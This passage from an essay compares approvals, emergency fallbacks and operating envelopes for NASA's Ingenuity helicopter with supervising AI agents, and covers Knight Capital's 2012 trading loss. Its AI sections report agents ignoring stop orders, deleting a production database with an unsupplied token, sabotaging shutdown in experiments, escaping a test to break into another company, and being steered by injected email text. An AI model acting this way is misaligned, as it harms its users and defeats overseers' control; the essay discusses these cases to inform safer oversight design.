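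If a flight has a probability p of breaking a limit, the chance of no failures in 247 independent simulated flights is (1 − p)^247, which falls to 5% when p is about 1.2%. The simulations are therefore good evidence against a risk much above 1.2% per flight, provided that the simulated conditions match the real ones. A risk of that size would mean about a 6% chance of at least one bad landing in the five flights that NASA had planned, and a 58% chance over 72 flights. The true risk may have been much lower, since the landings were not close to the limits, but enough testing for a month of flying may not be enough for three years.

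The simulations did not fully match real conditions. The wind data contained few rapid gusts, so Grip and colleagues warned that the simulations tended to underestimate tilt and rotation at touchdown. The simulated flights were also short hops over a small area, so they could support approval of the first flights more directly than approval of a journey of hundreds of metres across dunes. Real flights gradually provided evidence that the chamber could not, and the team used it to plan longer flights.

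### The dispute over "autonomous"

NASA called the first flight "autonomous" when it announced the date. Grip and colleagues had already described the helicopter as entirely autonomous during flight, though they noted in the same sentence that people would specify the waypoints from Earth.

Canham was more reserved, calling the arrangement "half-way autonomy" in the interview with IEEE Spectrum. The distance to Mars ruled out the crudest option, flying the helicopter with a joystick. In his view, true autonomy would mean giving the helicopter rules and goals, such as taking a picture of a particular rock, and letting it reason about them on board. Ingenuity instead followed a script and used its software to keep to the planned path when the wind pushed it away. The project had not had time to develop anything more advanced, and Canham did not present this approach as ideal.

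Three AeroVironment engineers described Ingenuity's autonomy differently. Ben Pipenberg said the helicopter made no navigation decisions and contrasted it with Perseverance, which had observed the terrain during its landing and acted on what it observed without human input. He told Inside Unmanned Systems that this was what an autonomous system would do. Jeremy Tyler said Ingenuity had a "simple autonomy" because it managed its own height and position, but that it did no sophisticated planning. Matt Keennon emphasized its constant decisions about balance. He said in Inside GNSS's *Inside Ingenuity with AeroVironment Part III* that the company had tried flying this type of helicopter without a control system and that it "goes bad quickly".

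Ingenuity was autonomous on every flight if autonomy means keeping itself upright, but not on Flight 6 if autonomy also requires choosing where to go, because people had made all those choices days earlier. Readers therefore can't learn much from the word "autonomous" alone about how much a supervisor has approved. Canham's description is more useful because it separates the script from the corrections, and people can ask which decisions belong to each for any machine.

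For the coding agent, a script in Canham's sense would list the files to open, the lines to change and the tests to run. The agent would only have to follow the list and handle small disturbances, such as a slow connection. But someone who could write that list would already have found the postage fault. People give such work to an agent largely because they do not know the steps yet, so they usually approve something closer to Canham's instruction about the rock.

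Even on Ingenuity, the division between human and software decisions changed over time. The engineers had considered hazard-detection software early in the project but had no time to include it. In July 2022 Grip told NASA's podcast that the team was working on an update to help the helicopter avoid obstacles when landing. *Safe and Fuel-Efficient Motion Planning for Lunar Propulsive Drones* (2026) recounts that, after the update, Ingenuity could use its downward camera to detect and avoid risky ground before it touched down. This was close to what Pipenberg had admired in Perseverance's landing. People still chose the route and the general landing area, but approving a flight now also meant letting the software choose a landing spot from pictures nobody on Earth had seen.

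## Stopping safely when nobody can give the order

Ingenuity's software could also end a flight early without human approval. The designers decided before the helicopter left Earth what it should do if something broke in mid-air.

A fallback response is what a system does when it detects a fault and cannot ask a person. Safe mode is a stable state in which a machine can safely wait for instructions. The two are easy to confuse because a spacecraft's usual fallback response is to enter safe mode. A probe coasting between planets typically switches off whatever it does not need, turns its solar panels towards the Sun and waits for its operators. It can often wait for days because it does not have to do anything to stay in flight. Other machines have no such state, so their fallback response is only the least harmful action available.

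### Why Ingenuity had to land

Grip and colleagues wrote that the helicopter had no "true safe mode" in flight. It was unstable without constant control, and its batteries could keep it up for only a minute or two, so hovering would only have delayed a fall. It responded to any serious fault by landing where it was.

Ingenuity's navigation computer estimated the helicopter's motion from pictures, and its flight computer used those estimates to set the blades. The navigation computer's operating system did not guarantee that each job would finish on time, so the designers expected short gaps between estimates. During a gap, the flight computer kept updating the last estimate using its own motion readings.

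If 50 updates in a row failed to arrive, which took a tenth of a second, the flight computer switched to a simpler way of estimating motion that used only the inertial sensor and the laser. At the same time it began an emergency landing, which would bring the helicopter down within a few seconds. It had to hurry because nothing corrected its estimate of sideways speed without the camera:

speed error = acceleration error × time

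If the software's estimate of the helicopter's tilt were off by 1.5 degrees, it would count about 0.1 metres per second squared of Martian gravity as sideways acceleration. A normal descent from five metres takes five seconds, and by then the software's estimate of sideways speed would be off by 0.5 metres per second, the highest sideways speed the designers allowed at touchdown.

A fault in the flight computer led to a different handover. The computer's processor ran two cores in step so that it could detect a radiation-induced error within one cycle. A separate chip then passed control to a spare flight computer, which had received the same sensor data since the start of the flight and kept its own estimate of the helicopter's motion. The chip also gave the spare a small record saved just before the fault, so it could take over at once. The spare then landed the helicopter instead of finishing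 the route, presumably because there was no second spare.

Landing early was also dangerous, because the team had chosen the planned landing site but the ground under the rest of the route might be rocky or steep. Grip and colleagues therefore reserved the emergency landing for serious faults, such as a lasting loss of sensor data or the failure of a computer. Their choice fits the rule that a machine should stop only when continuing is more likely to wreck it than stopping is. If landing on unchecked ground would wreck the helicopter one time in ten, it should keep flying after a fault that causes a crash one time in twenty and land after one that causes a crash half the time. Ingenuity later used the emergency landing on Flight 71 and other flights.

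### A stop that cost only time

On the ground the helicopter could wait, so its software could stop at the first sign of trouble. On 9 April 2021, JPL tried to spin the rotors at full speed on Mars for the first time. A watchdog timer, which halts a process when a step does not happen on time, ended the test early as the flight computer was switching from pre-flight to flight mode. The helicopter was unharmed and sent back all its telemetry, and NASA's *Mars Helicopter Flight Delayed to No Earlier than April 14* (2021) reported that the timer had "worked as planned". The news outlet KRDO later compared the timer to a safe mode, which is a reasonable comparison for a helicopter on the ground.

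The team considered fixing the problem either by changing and reinstalling the flight control software or by adding a few commands from Earth to slightly alter the timing of the switch to flight mode. At first it preferred new software, which NASA's *Work Progresses Toward Ingenuity's First Flight on Mars* (2021) called "the most robust path forward", and engineers at JPL began reviewing and testing it.

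Days later, the team chose the extra commands. Aung, the project manager, gave the reasons in NASA's *Why We Choose to Try Our First Helicopter Flight on Monday* (2021). The existing software had been stable for nearly two years, and the extra commands did not change it. Tests on Ingenuity suggested the commands would work about 85% of the time. If they failed, the helicopter would stay safely on the ground and the team could try again another day. The team also sent the new software to the rover to keep there as a backup.

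A 15% chance of failure would have been alarming in the air. On the ground, two attempts in a row would both fail only about 2% of the time (0.15 × 0.15), if each attempt was independent. The commands worked for a full-speed test on 16 April and for the first flight three days later, but the helicopter did not take off for Flight 4 on 29 April. NASA's *Mars Helicopter's Flight Four Rescheduled* (2021) attributes this to the known problem, and Ingenuity flew the next day. The chance of at least one such failure in four attempts was about 48% (1 − 0.85^4).

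In June the team installed new flight computer software to remove the fault for good. The team first spun the rotors at only 50 revolutions per minute, then flew Flight 8 successfully (NASA, *Flight 8 Success, Software Updates, and Next Steps*, 2021).

### How Flight 6 survived

Flight 6 went wrong in a way that did not trigger an emergency landing. About 54 seconds after takeoff, near the end of the 150-metre first leg, a fault in the stream of navigation pictures caused the software to lose one of them. Grip explained for NASA that every later picture then arrived with an inaccurate timestamp. The missing picture itself mattered little, since the stream carried thirty a second.

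Because the time was wrong, the software looked in the wrong place for the rocks in each picture. It treated the difference as an error in its estimate of the helicopter's motion, wrongly adjusted the estimate, and steered by the result. The helicopter sped up, slowed down and swung back and forth, at times tilting by more than 20 degrees and drawing bursts of extra power. If the flight lasted the planned 140 seconds, this went on for well over a minute. The helicopter still completed its route and landed safely within about 5 metres of the intended place.

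The rule about missing updates did not help, because the navigation computer evidently kept sending its estimates on time, even though they were wrong. Grip gave most of the credit to the stability margin, which is how much error the control system could tolerate before the helicopter went out of control. The designers had made this margin large, allowing for errors in timing as well as in measurement, and earlier flights had never needed all of it. The rotors, the devices that set the blade angles and the power supply also had enough in reserve for the violent corrections.

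The rule against using the camera close to the ground also helped, because it ended the false corrections just before touchdown. The helicopter levelled out and landed at its normal speed.

An emergency landing might have worked too. The helicopter would have stopped using the camera in its calculations at once and probably stopped swinging much sooner, but it would have come down on ground that nobody had picked. The software could also start an emergency landing only for a fault that the designers had programmed it to detect, while the margin gave some protection against faults they had not thought of.

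The team suspected that taking large colour pictures had overloaded the navigation computer and made it drop a navigation picture, so it took no colour pictures on Flights 7 and 8. It also prepared an update that would let the helicopter detect and correct mismatched timestamps and keep flying.

### What a stopped agent leaves behind

Unlike a helicopter in flight, an AI agent can wait indefinitely when its harness stops calling the model, so in a narrow sense every agent has a safe mode. But whatever the agent was changing may not be in a safe state. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates the information an agent has gathered, which the harness can always cut back to an earlier point, from the changes the agent has made to the outside world. Some actions change nothing, some make changes that can be acceptably repaired, and some make changes that cannot reasonably be repaired.

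The cost of stopping therefore depends on the task and on the moment. Suppose the online shop from the earlier example gives agents several kinds of work:

| Work in progress | What a sudden stop leaves behind | A better fallback response |
|---|---|---|
| Searching files for the postage fault | Nothing has changed | Stop and wait |
| Editing a separate copy of the code | A half-finished change that no customer uses | Stop, and restore the last saved version if necessary |
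| Moving orders to a new database | Some orders in each database | Finish or reverse the current batch, then stop |
| Buying dollars to pay a supplier, with a matching sale still to come | Money exposed to changes in the exchange rate | Complete the sale within a price limit set beforehand |
| Shutting an intruder out of the shop's computers | Some accounts locked, others open, and an intruder who has been warned | Keep the locks in place and alert a person |

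Careful planning can make a task safer to stop. Suppose the shop has 100,000 orders and the agent stops after moving 60,000 of them. If it deleted each original as it went, the shop has no complete database to run on. If it was only copying, the old database still works and someone can finish the job on Monday. An agent can stop safely at most points if it copies everything, checks the copy, switches the shop over and only then deletes the originals.

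Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, compares machines by how they can stop, and describes a similar problem in chemical plants. A running plant keeps heat, pressure and reactive materials under control, and an abrupt halt can release them. Operators shut it down in a fixed order, using automatic systems to bring it to a defined safe state. Perez adds that a halted agent can leave behind scheduled tasks and instructions it has already sent, and that a clean stop has to include dealing with each of them.

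Ingenuity's emergency landing was an orderly shutdown that its designers wrote before the flight. An AI agent without a prepared fallback usually keeps working.

### Two agents that nobody stopped in time

In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to sort her email. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to take no action until she said so. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which the harness shortens the earlier conversation to fit the model's context window. By her account, the agent lost her instruction in the process.

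Willison (2026) reproduces her post and her messages. At 6:00 p.m. she asked the agent what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she told it not to do that, then to stop, and finally wrote "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept running commands meant to move old emails to the trash. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes the damage more cautiously, saying that the agent reportedly tried to delete her emails.

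Yue's messages were only text for the model to read. Ending the program on the computer stopped the loop that called the model, so it worked regardless of what the model would have written next. Her approval requirement was also only text, and shortening the conversation removed it.

Two months later, an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use to manage bookings. Crane, the founder, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when it found that some login details did not match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume, using an access token (a kind of digital key) it had found in an unrelated file. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups stored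 on the same volume. The company went back to a three-month-old copy, and on Saturday morning people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of who they were.

Crane had given the agent written rules against destructive commands. When asked afterwards, the agent listed the rules it had broken. This suggests that it could state the rules, but a model's later explanation is not reliable evidence of why it acted.

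Abdelwahab, an employee of Railway, which hosted the database, reported in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company had since recovered the data. Crane confirmed this, according to *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026). The two companies disagree about some of the causes. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited to particular tasks, while Abdelwahab wrote that narrower tokens existed but that Railway had not made it obvious which one to choose.

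They agree that an undo was missing. A person who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to reverse it, but a program that sent the same request deleted it immediately. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced that programs now get the same 48 hours. Nobody could have stopped the deletion in nine seconds, but someone would very probably have noticed a missing database within two days. Like the margin that saved Flight 6, the delay limits the damage even when no software detects a problem.

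Abdelwahab also said that a person who makes a mistake tends to stop and ask for help, while an agent tends to keep going and may make things worse. He gave no figures, and Railway had an interest in spreading the blame, but Yue's agent behaved much the same way.

### Whether agents obey a stop

*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) sets a useful standard for obeying a stop in the middle of a task. The agent must issue no further commands and report why it stopped. The test uses a routine server check, so the agent always has work left when the order arrives.

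Some experiments have found that models resist being shut down. In one that Perez reviews, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Some models sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs so that they could finish a task, even when the researchers had told them to allow the shutdown. Most of the models became more likely to resist when that instruction was in the system prompt, the standing instructions that normally take priority over a user's message.

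Those tests included OpenAI's GPT-5 and other models from 2025, and newer models may behave differently. Perez also points out that the situations were artificial, that models often suspect a test, and that nobody knows how often they resist in ordinary use. In a set of realistic, harmless scenarios, models resisted shutdown about 16% of the time and avoided effort 26% of the time. In ordinary use, an agent more often drifts off course through a series of small, reasonable-looking steps. One study found that a simple monitor could flag about 95% of violations, on average between three and four steps before they happened.

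Agents can also be too obedient, and a stop command that anyone can imitate can be used to do damage. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative rights because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's.

Redirecting an agent can be as hard as stopping it. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) interrupted six capable models while they worked on websites, and added to, revised or withdrew part of the request. The models often continued with assumptions that no longer held, or failed to reconcile what they had already done with the new request. For example, if a user cancels half of an order, the agent has to keep track of which parts it has already placed.

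### Why a kill switch may not be enough

Perez's main argument is that a single kill switch does not suit an agent whose work is spread over several companies' systems. The developer, the business using the agent and the hosting company can each stop only part of it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from an internal test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI took another four days to trace it to its own agents. A kill switch at OpenAI would not have helped before then, because nobody there knew they needed to use it.

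Perez also had two language models classify about 1,400 reported AI incidents. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 he kept, nobody stopped the system. This is weak evidence about kill switches for agents, since the incidents include deepfakes and biased risk scores. The figure also does not mean that people tried to stop the system and failed. Where agents were involved and a stop would have been possible, the technical means to stop them was usually missing.

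Perez does identify a way to stop an agent without the model's cooperation. Ordinary software carries out the model's requests, so people can cut the agent off by cancelling its passwords, closing its accounts or breaking its connections. This is why Yue's run to her computer worked. But people still need to know every account and machine the agent is using, and Crane did not know them all.

Cutting an agent off also prevents it from cleaning up. If someone cancels its passwords halfway through moving the shop's orders, it can neither finish the batch nor reverse it. Another program or a person has to do one or the other, and needs to know exactly how far the agent got. Few agents have a backup comparable to Ingenuity's spare flight computer, which could land the helicopter because it had followed the whole flight and received a record of the last moment before the fault.

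### What rollback cannot undo

Most proposals for such a program borrow from databases. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described the saga, a long job split into small steps, each paired with another step that compensates for it. If the job fails, the software runs the compensating steps in reverse order. An agent that had reserved stock, charged a card and booked a courier would cancel the courier, refund the card and release the stock.

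The first difficulty is writing the compensating steps. One system, SagaLLM, has a language model help produce them, but *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) objects that the model can make mistakes there too. RAC describes keeping the compensating steps in a stack in ordinary code, with the most recent on top. *POLAR* (2026) criticises existing systems for working out the compensating steps from the record of what the agent did, because people can then examine them only after the agent has acted. Someone approving a task in advance would want to see those steps first, just as Ingenuity's team knew before every flight that a serious fault would make the helicopter land.

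Some actions, such as sending an email, cannot be undone. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) notes that a request to another company's software may have effects that the sender cannot reverse. When several agents work on the same data, undoing one agent's changes may disturb the others' later work. Refunding a customer who was charged twice returns the money, but it does not remove the charge from the bank statement or undo the annoyance.

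Restarting an agent can also cause harm. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep running and remember earlier work, warns that an agent restored to an earlier point may repeat an action whose effects are still in place. If the harness restores the shop's agent to the moment before it paid a supplier, the agent may pay the supplier again. Of the 435 works the survey classified, only 27 offered any rollback mechanism. Those are mostly research systems and may not reflect commercial products, where a feature as simple as Railway's 48-hour delay can provide much of the same protection.

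## The conditions under which an approval holds

Fallback responses and undo features limit the damage after something goes wrong, but they do not make an approval sound. JPL's engineers approved flights based on tests that covered certain winds, slopes and kinds of ground. An operating envelope is the range of conditions and actions for which engineers have designed and tested a system. The tests support an approval inside that envelope, but outside it people have to rely on weaker evidence, such as a simulation or the experience of earlier flights.

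### The envelope in figures

Before launch, Grip and colleagues published the conditions they assumed for flights on Mars:

| Condition | Assumed range |
|---|---|
| Air density | 0.014 to 0.02 kilograms per cubic metre |
| Horizontal wind | Up to 9 metres per second |
| Vertical wind | Up to 2 metres per second |
| Gusts | Up to 3.5 metres per second |
| Slope of the landing area | Up to 10 degrees, measured over 0.6 metres |
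| Bumps and dips under the route | About 10% of the flight height |
| Texture of the ground | Enough visible features for the camera to follow |

The slope limit allowed the ground to rise by about 10 centimetres across the 0.6-metre-wide landing gear. At the usual flight height of five metres, the helicopter could cross bumps of about half a metre. The ground needed texture because the navigation software picked the 28 sharpest features in each of nine sections of a reference picture, 252 in all, and looked for them in later pictures.

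The conditions also affected one another. The designers wanted to keep the helicopter's speed through the air below 10 metres per second, so in a 9-metre-per-second headwind it could move forward over the ground at only 1 metre per second, half the top speed planned for the test flights.

The software could keep the helicopter's speed and acceleration within set limits, but it could not control whether the wind stayed below 9 metres per second or whether the ground had rocks rather than bare sand. For those conditions, the approval depended on the forecasts and pictures that people had checked before the flight.

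### Flying beyond the tests

The original plan was five flights from one inspected area in a single season. By July 2021, Ingenuity had used five airfields, three of which the team had picked from satellite images alone, Grip and Balaram wrote in NASA's *We're Going Big for Flight 9* (2021). Flight 9 would go much further beyond the tests, crossing 625 metres of the Séítah dunes at up to 5 metres per second. Grip and Balaram warned that the navigation software had no features to handle Séítah's slopes, and called the risk "significantly elevated".

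The problem was that the software assumed the ground was flat. High ground passes through a camera's view faster than low ground, and the software attributed the difference to the helicopter's motion. The worst result was a heading error. On a straight 625-metre route, a constant heading error of just over 4 degrees puts a helicopter 47 metres off course.

The team could not remove the assumption when planning a flight, so it took precautions. It simulated the flight, slowed the helicopter where the route dipped into an eroded crater, adjusted some navigation settings, and chose a landing area with a radius of 50 metres. The precautions were sufficient. Ingenuity landed 47 metres from the centre, three metres inside the edge of the area, according to NASA's *Flight 9 Was a Nail-Biter, but Ingenuity Came Through With Flying Colors*.

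Later that summer the air became too thin. Grip explained in NASA's *Flying on Mars Is Getting Harder and Harder* (2021) that the team had prepared for densities down to 0.0145 kilograms per cubic metre and now expected 0.012. The lift that a rotor can produce depends roughly on two quantities:

maximum lift ∝ air density × (rotor speed)²

At a density of 0.0145, Ingenuity could produce at least 30% more lift than it needed to hover. At 0.012, the same rotor speed would produce about 8% more than needed (1.30 × 0.012 / 0.0145 ≈ 1.08), which matches the margin Grip feared. Raising the speed by about 6%, to 2,700 revolutions per minute, would multiply the lift by about 1.13 and restore the margin to roughly 22%.

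But nobody had run Ingenuity's rotors that fast, even on Earth. Drag might rise steeply as the blade tips approached the speed of sound, or the faster rotation might shake the helicopter at a damaging frequency. So the team first spun the rotors on the ground at 2,800 revolutions per minute, and NASA's *2,800 RPM Spin a Success, but Flight 14 Delayed to Post Conjunction* reported that the test went well. In October 2021, the helicopter made a 23-second hop at 2,700. It never flew with the rotors turning faster. NASA (2026) explains that this kept the tips at about 70% of the speed of sound in still air, so a sudden gust would not push them past it.

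In November 2022 the team extended the envelope again, this time with a software update. The update helped the helicopter avoid hazards on landing and supplied maps of the terrain's height, so the software no longer had to assume the ground was flat. NASA's *Flight 34 Was Short But Significant* (2022) describes the first trial, an 18-second hop, and adds that greater accuracy would let the pilots use smaller airfields. Because the maps worked by helping the software interpret camera images, they could not help much where the images showed almost nothing.

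### Flights 70 to 72

On 22 December 2023, Flight 70 crossed the widest stretch of nearly featureless sand Ingenuity had flown over, according to JPL's *Ingenuity's View of Sand Ripples During Flight 70* (2024). Travis Brown, the helicopter's chief engineer, later said at a briefing covered by SpaceNews that the navigation system was "starting to struggle", though the team had seen similar difficulties before. On Flight 71 these difficulties triggered an emergency landing. The helicopter touched down moving sideways at about 2.5 metres per second, five times the design limit. It bounced and ploughed through the sand but appeared undamaged.

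The team planned Flight 72, on 18 January 2024, as a short vertical hop to check the helicopter's systems and find out where it was. JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024) gives the timings:

- In the first 19 seconds, the helicopter climbed to 12 metres, hovered and took pictures.
- At 19 seconds, it began to descend.
- At about 20 seconds, the navigation system could no longer find enough features to track.
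- By 32 seconds, the helicopter was on the ground and radio contact had stopped.

The height of the hop probably made the loss of features more dangerous, because speed errors grow for as long as the software works without the camera. A small tilt error that would bring the speed error to the touchdown limit in a five-second descent would bring it to 1.2 metres per second after 12 seconds, more than twice the limit.

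In the sequence JPL considers most likely, the helicopter hit the slope of a sand ripple while moving fast sideways, which made it pitch and roll. The sudden change of angle overloaded the blades, and all four snapped about a third of the way in from the tip. The damaged rotors then shook so hard that the rest of one blade tore off at the root, and the motors drew so much power that the radio cut out. JPL regained contact the next day but had to wait several more days for pictures of the damage.

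Engineers first thought that a blade had struck the ground, according to The Space Review's *The future of robotic Mars exploration*. They dropped this idea because all four blades had broken at the same weak point, which suggested similar loads on each. Grip told the briefing that some details remained uncertain, and that fatigue or unseen damage from Flight 71 could have made the blades break just before touchdown instead of after it.

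The head of AeroVironment's Ingenuity team wrote in The Space Review's *The ongoing triumph of Ingenuity* that the helicopter may also have begun to track its own shadow as it came down. On bare sand, a shadow can be the sharpest feature in the image. It also moves with the helicopter, so software that tracked it as if it were a rock would underestimate the helicopter's speed.

JPL said in December 2024 that NASA would publish the full assessment as a technical report within weeks. No public copy seems to be available, so this account of the cause relies on JPL's summary and the engineers' briefing. According to both, the navigation system had too little to track on the ground.

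### A failure of supervision or an accepted risk

One can read the accident as a failure of supervision, in which the team kept approving flights after the reasons for approving them no longer held. JPL had designed the navigation system for flat, pebbly ground. Teddy Tzanetos, the project manager, said in NASA's *Ingenuity's Final Flight* (2024) that the logs of Flights 70 and 71 showed the number of tracked features falling. The hop at 2,700 revolutions per minute had tested a change before longer flights depended on it. Flight 72 was just as short, but it exposed the helicopter again to the condition that had just forced it down. Because Flight 72 was vertical, the helicopter also had to land on the same sand.

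The team says it knew the risk and took it. Tzanetos said there was "no other path" for the helicopter to take, so the best course was to adjust what settings they could and learn as much as possible. He called the outcome a kind of victory because "we finally found the edge" of what Ingenuity could do. NASA had put the project in a high-risk, low-budget category, in which it would have accepted a helicopter that never flew.

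About 60 flights into the mission, the Space Review contributor asked colleagues whether they would rather end it by retiring the helicopter somewhere scenic or by giving it harder tasks until it failed at one. Opinions were strong, but an overwhelming majority wanted to keep flying because they thought a technology demonstration should continue to teach them about flight on Mars.

The evidence favours an accepted risk, at least in the sense that the team knew it had left the conditions for which JPL designed the navigation system. Both of these accounts appeared after the crash, when people may be tempted to describe a loss as a choice, but Grip and Balaram had made the same argument for Flight 9 two and a half years earlier, before anyone knew how that flight would turn out. It is harder to say whether the team judged the size of the risk correctly, because none of these accounts includes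 an estimate of the chance of a crash on Flight 72 or a record of whether anyone proposed a lower hop with a shorter descent.

The choice was also easier to justify because the team was mainly risking its own helicopter, which had already made 14 times as many flights as planned. For the larger helicopters meant to collect rock samples, NASA wanted a design in which no single failure could end the mission. Tzanetos's team worked to that stricter standard while it was still flying Ingenuity over the sand.

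### Described and enforced limits

People who approve an agent's work also have some range of conditions and actions in mind. Suppose the online shop has found its postage fault and asks an agent to refund the customers it overcharged. The shop can describe a limit by telling the agent never to refund more than $50 on an order. It can also enforce the limit by having the payment software reject any larger refund. The instruction works only if the model still has it and follows it. Yue's agent lost its instruction, and Crane's agent broke rules it could recite. The payment software rejects a $60 refund even if the agent has lost the instruction or doesn't follow it.

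In *Agent-Native Applications*, Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026) use the term "behavioral envelope" for what an application built around agents may do. They propose that developers write the envelope into a specification listing the agents, tools, data and points where a person must step in. Software outside the model then checks the agents' interactions against the specification, so that control of the application doesn't rely on any agent's self-restraint. Their prototype demonstrates some of the mechanisms, but it cannot show how well such an envelope would work in a business.

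Several existing kinds of enforcement don't require anyone to predict why an agent might go wrong. Permissions can let an agent read the shop's orders but not delete them. An isolated environment, or sandbox, confines the agent's programs to certain files and network connections. A spending cap makes the payment system refuse further transactions once spending reaches a set total.

The conditions on an approval need to apply when the agent acts. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, argue that software should decide on each tool call separately, instead of giving the agent broad access at the start and trusting it from then on. Their review of 89 sources found few documented deployments in which people could reliably trace every important action to a person, keep it within what that person had delegated, and contest it afterwards.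 The two main gaps they name are enforcement while the agent is running and limits on the combined effect of a series of permitted actions.

The refunds show why the total matters. If the agent makes 120 refunds an hour at $50 each, it can pay out $48,000 in an eight-hour night without breaking the limit on any single refund. For a fault that nobody notices, the largest possible loss is:

loss = limit per action × actions per hour × hours before anyone notices

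A separate cap of $1,000 a day would stop the refunds after ten minutes, even if nobody was awake. But if the shop runs ten agents and gives each its own cap, together they can lose $10,000 a day. The software has to apply the cap to the shop's total refunds, including those that agents have requested but the bank has not yet paid.

### Noticing that conditions have changed

Enforced limits control what an agent does but do little to show whether it is working in the conditions in which people tested it. Yue's test inbox was too small to reveal the problem that her real one caused. A harness can measure the length of a conversation, so it could have paused the agent before shortening the conversation.

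Ingenuity's engineers had a useful warning sign in the number of features that the camera tracked. Agents offer some rough equivalents. A harness could record when an agent:

- works through more text than in any test;
- calls a tool or opens a type of file that the tests did not include;
- has an unusual share of its calls fail, or keeps retrying the same one;
- uses a password or access token that nobody supplied for the task;
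- runs on a new version of the model or of a tool.

The token that Crane's agent found in an unrelated file would have met the fourth condition before the agent deleted anything. The harness could then have stopped the agent and asked a person, which Ingenuity could not do while flying 12 metres above the sand.

These signs are only substitutes for knowing the envelope, and someone has to choose the thresholds. If they are too sensitive, people will face constant false alarms. Other changes may produce no sign at all. Suppose the shop starts selling to Norway, but its test cases did not cover Norwegian tax on postage. The agent calls the usual tools, every call succeeds, and every Norwegian refund is wrong. Grip and colleagues could describe most of a helicopter's surroundings with a few physical quantities, but a shop would struggle to describe all the orders and messages its agent might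 meet in an equally short list.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

In an older case from stock trading, software acted faster than the people watching it could respond. On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a firm that handled about a tenth of trading in listed American shares, lost more than $460 million because of a software error. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator, found when it investigated.

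Knight used a program called a router to split each customer's order into smaller ones and send them to the market. The router still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. It originally counted the shares it had bought or sold and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere in the program and did not test the old function again. After that, the function would no longer have stopped when an order was complete, but nobody was using it.

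In July 2012 Knight installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers. A technician missed the eighth, and no second person checked the work. The new code reused the signal that had once switched on the old function, so when orders carrying that signal reached the eighth server on 1 August, they started the old function.

From about 8:01 a.m., before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the router and an error involving the old function. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. In the first 45 minutes of trading, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, about 1,500 a second. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and had sold $3.15 billion of shares that it would have to buy back.

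Senior staff saw a large position building in one account soon after the market opened. Knight had set a $2 million limit for that account but had not connected it to anything that could stop trading. The screen showed the position without the limit, so anyone watching had to know the limit already. The screen also fell behind when trading was heavy. At that morning's average rate, the unwanted positions would have passed $2 million in about a second.

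Knight's technology team then made the problem worse. They tried to find the fault while the router was still trading, and removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. Those servers began running the old function too. Knight had no procedure for when staff should disconnect a faulty system from the market.

### What pre-trade limits catch and miss

The SEC already had a rule against this kind of accident, Rule 15c3-5, which it adopted in 2010 and which took effect in stages during 2011. It requires firms with direct access to the market to have controls that stop an order from going out if it would take the firm past a preset financial limit. The controls must also be designed to block orders that are clearly the wrong price or size, or that seem to be duplicates. The firm has to review the controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify them every year.

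A limit of this kind would have caught Knight's error even if no one knew about the old function. The SEC also pointed to a simpler control, comparing the orders entering the router with those leaving it. Either could have acted within seconds, while people were still working out which program was responsible. Neither would have sold the shares Knight already held, so the limit has to be low enough for the firm to survive whatever it bought before the limit took effect.

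Knight did have some limits, and their gaps show how a limit can fail. One blocked orders at prices more than 9.5% away from the best price in the market. It did not apply to the 212 orders, because they had arrived before the market opened, and it would not have blocked a large number of trades at ordinary prices. Some trading groups had limits on their positions, but these did not count orders that had not yet gone through.

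A cap on money does not stop an agent from taking a harmful action that costs nothing, so it would not have protected Crane's database. Caps also don't prevent losses that build up slowly, such as the discounts on Claude's metal cubes. And an action can be within every limit but serve the wrong person. Surapani and colleagues describe how text from an email or a web page can steer an agent into using its authority on a stranger's behalf. If an email persuades the shop's agent to refund $40 to someone who bought nothing, the payment software treats it as an ordinary refund.

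The rule also did not ensure that Knight built the controls. In its first review, Knight mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The chief executive certified that Knight had "processes" to comply, which was not the certification the rule required. The SEC (2013) imposed a $12 million penalty in its first case under the rule, and Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

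Knight had also received a warning ten months earlier. In October 2011 one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to quote prices in the real market and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system responsible and added a check of the test data to a recovery checklist. It did not look for the same weakness in its other systems, so the router still had no automatic limit the following August.

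## Reviewing the work between stretches

Knight reviewed its first accident, but the review did not prevent the second. Reviewing one stretch of work makes the next safer only if people see the right evidence and act on it in time. A checkpoint is a point where a machine pauses, or where someone examines its work, so that a person can approve, correct or end what it is doing.

### Kinds of checkpoint

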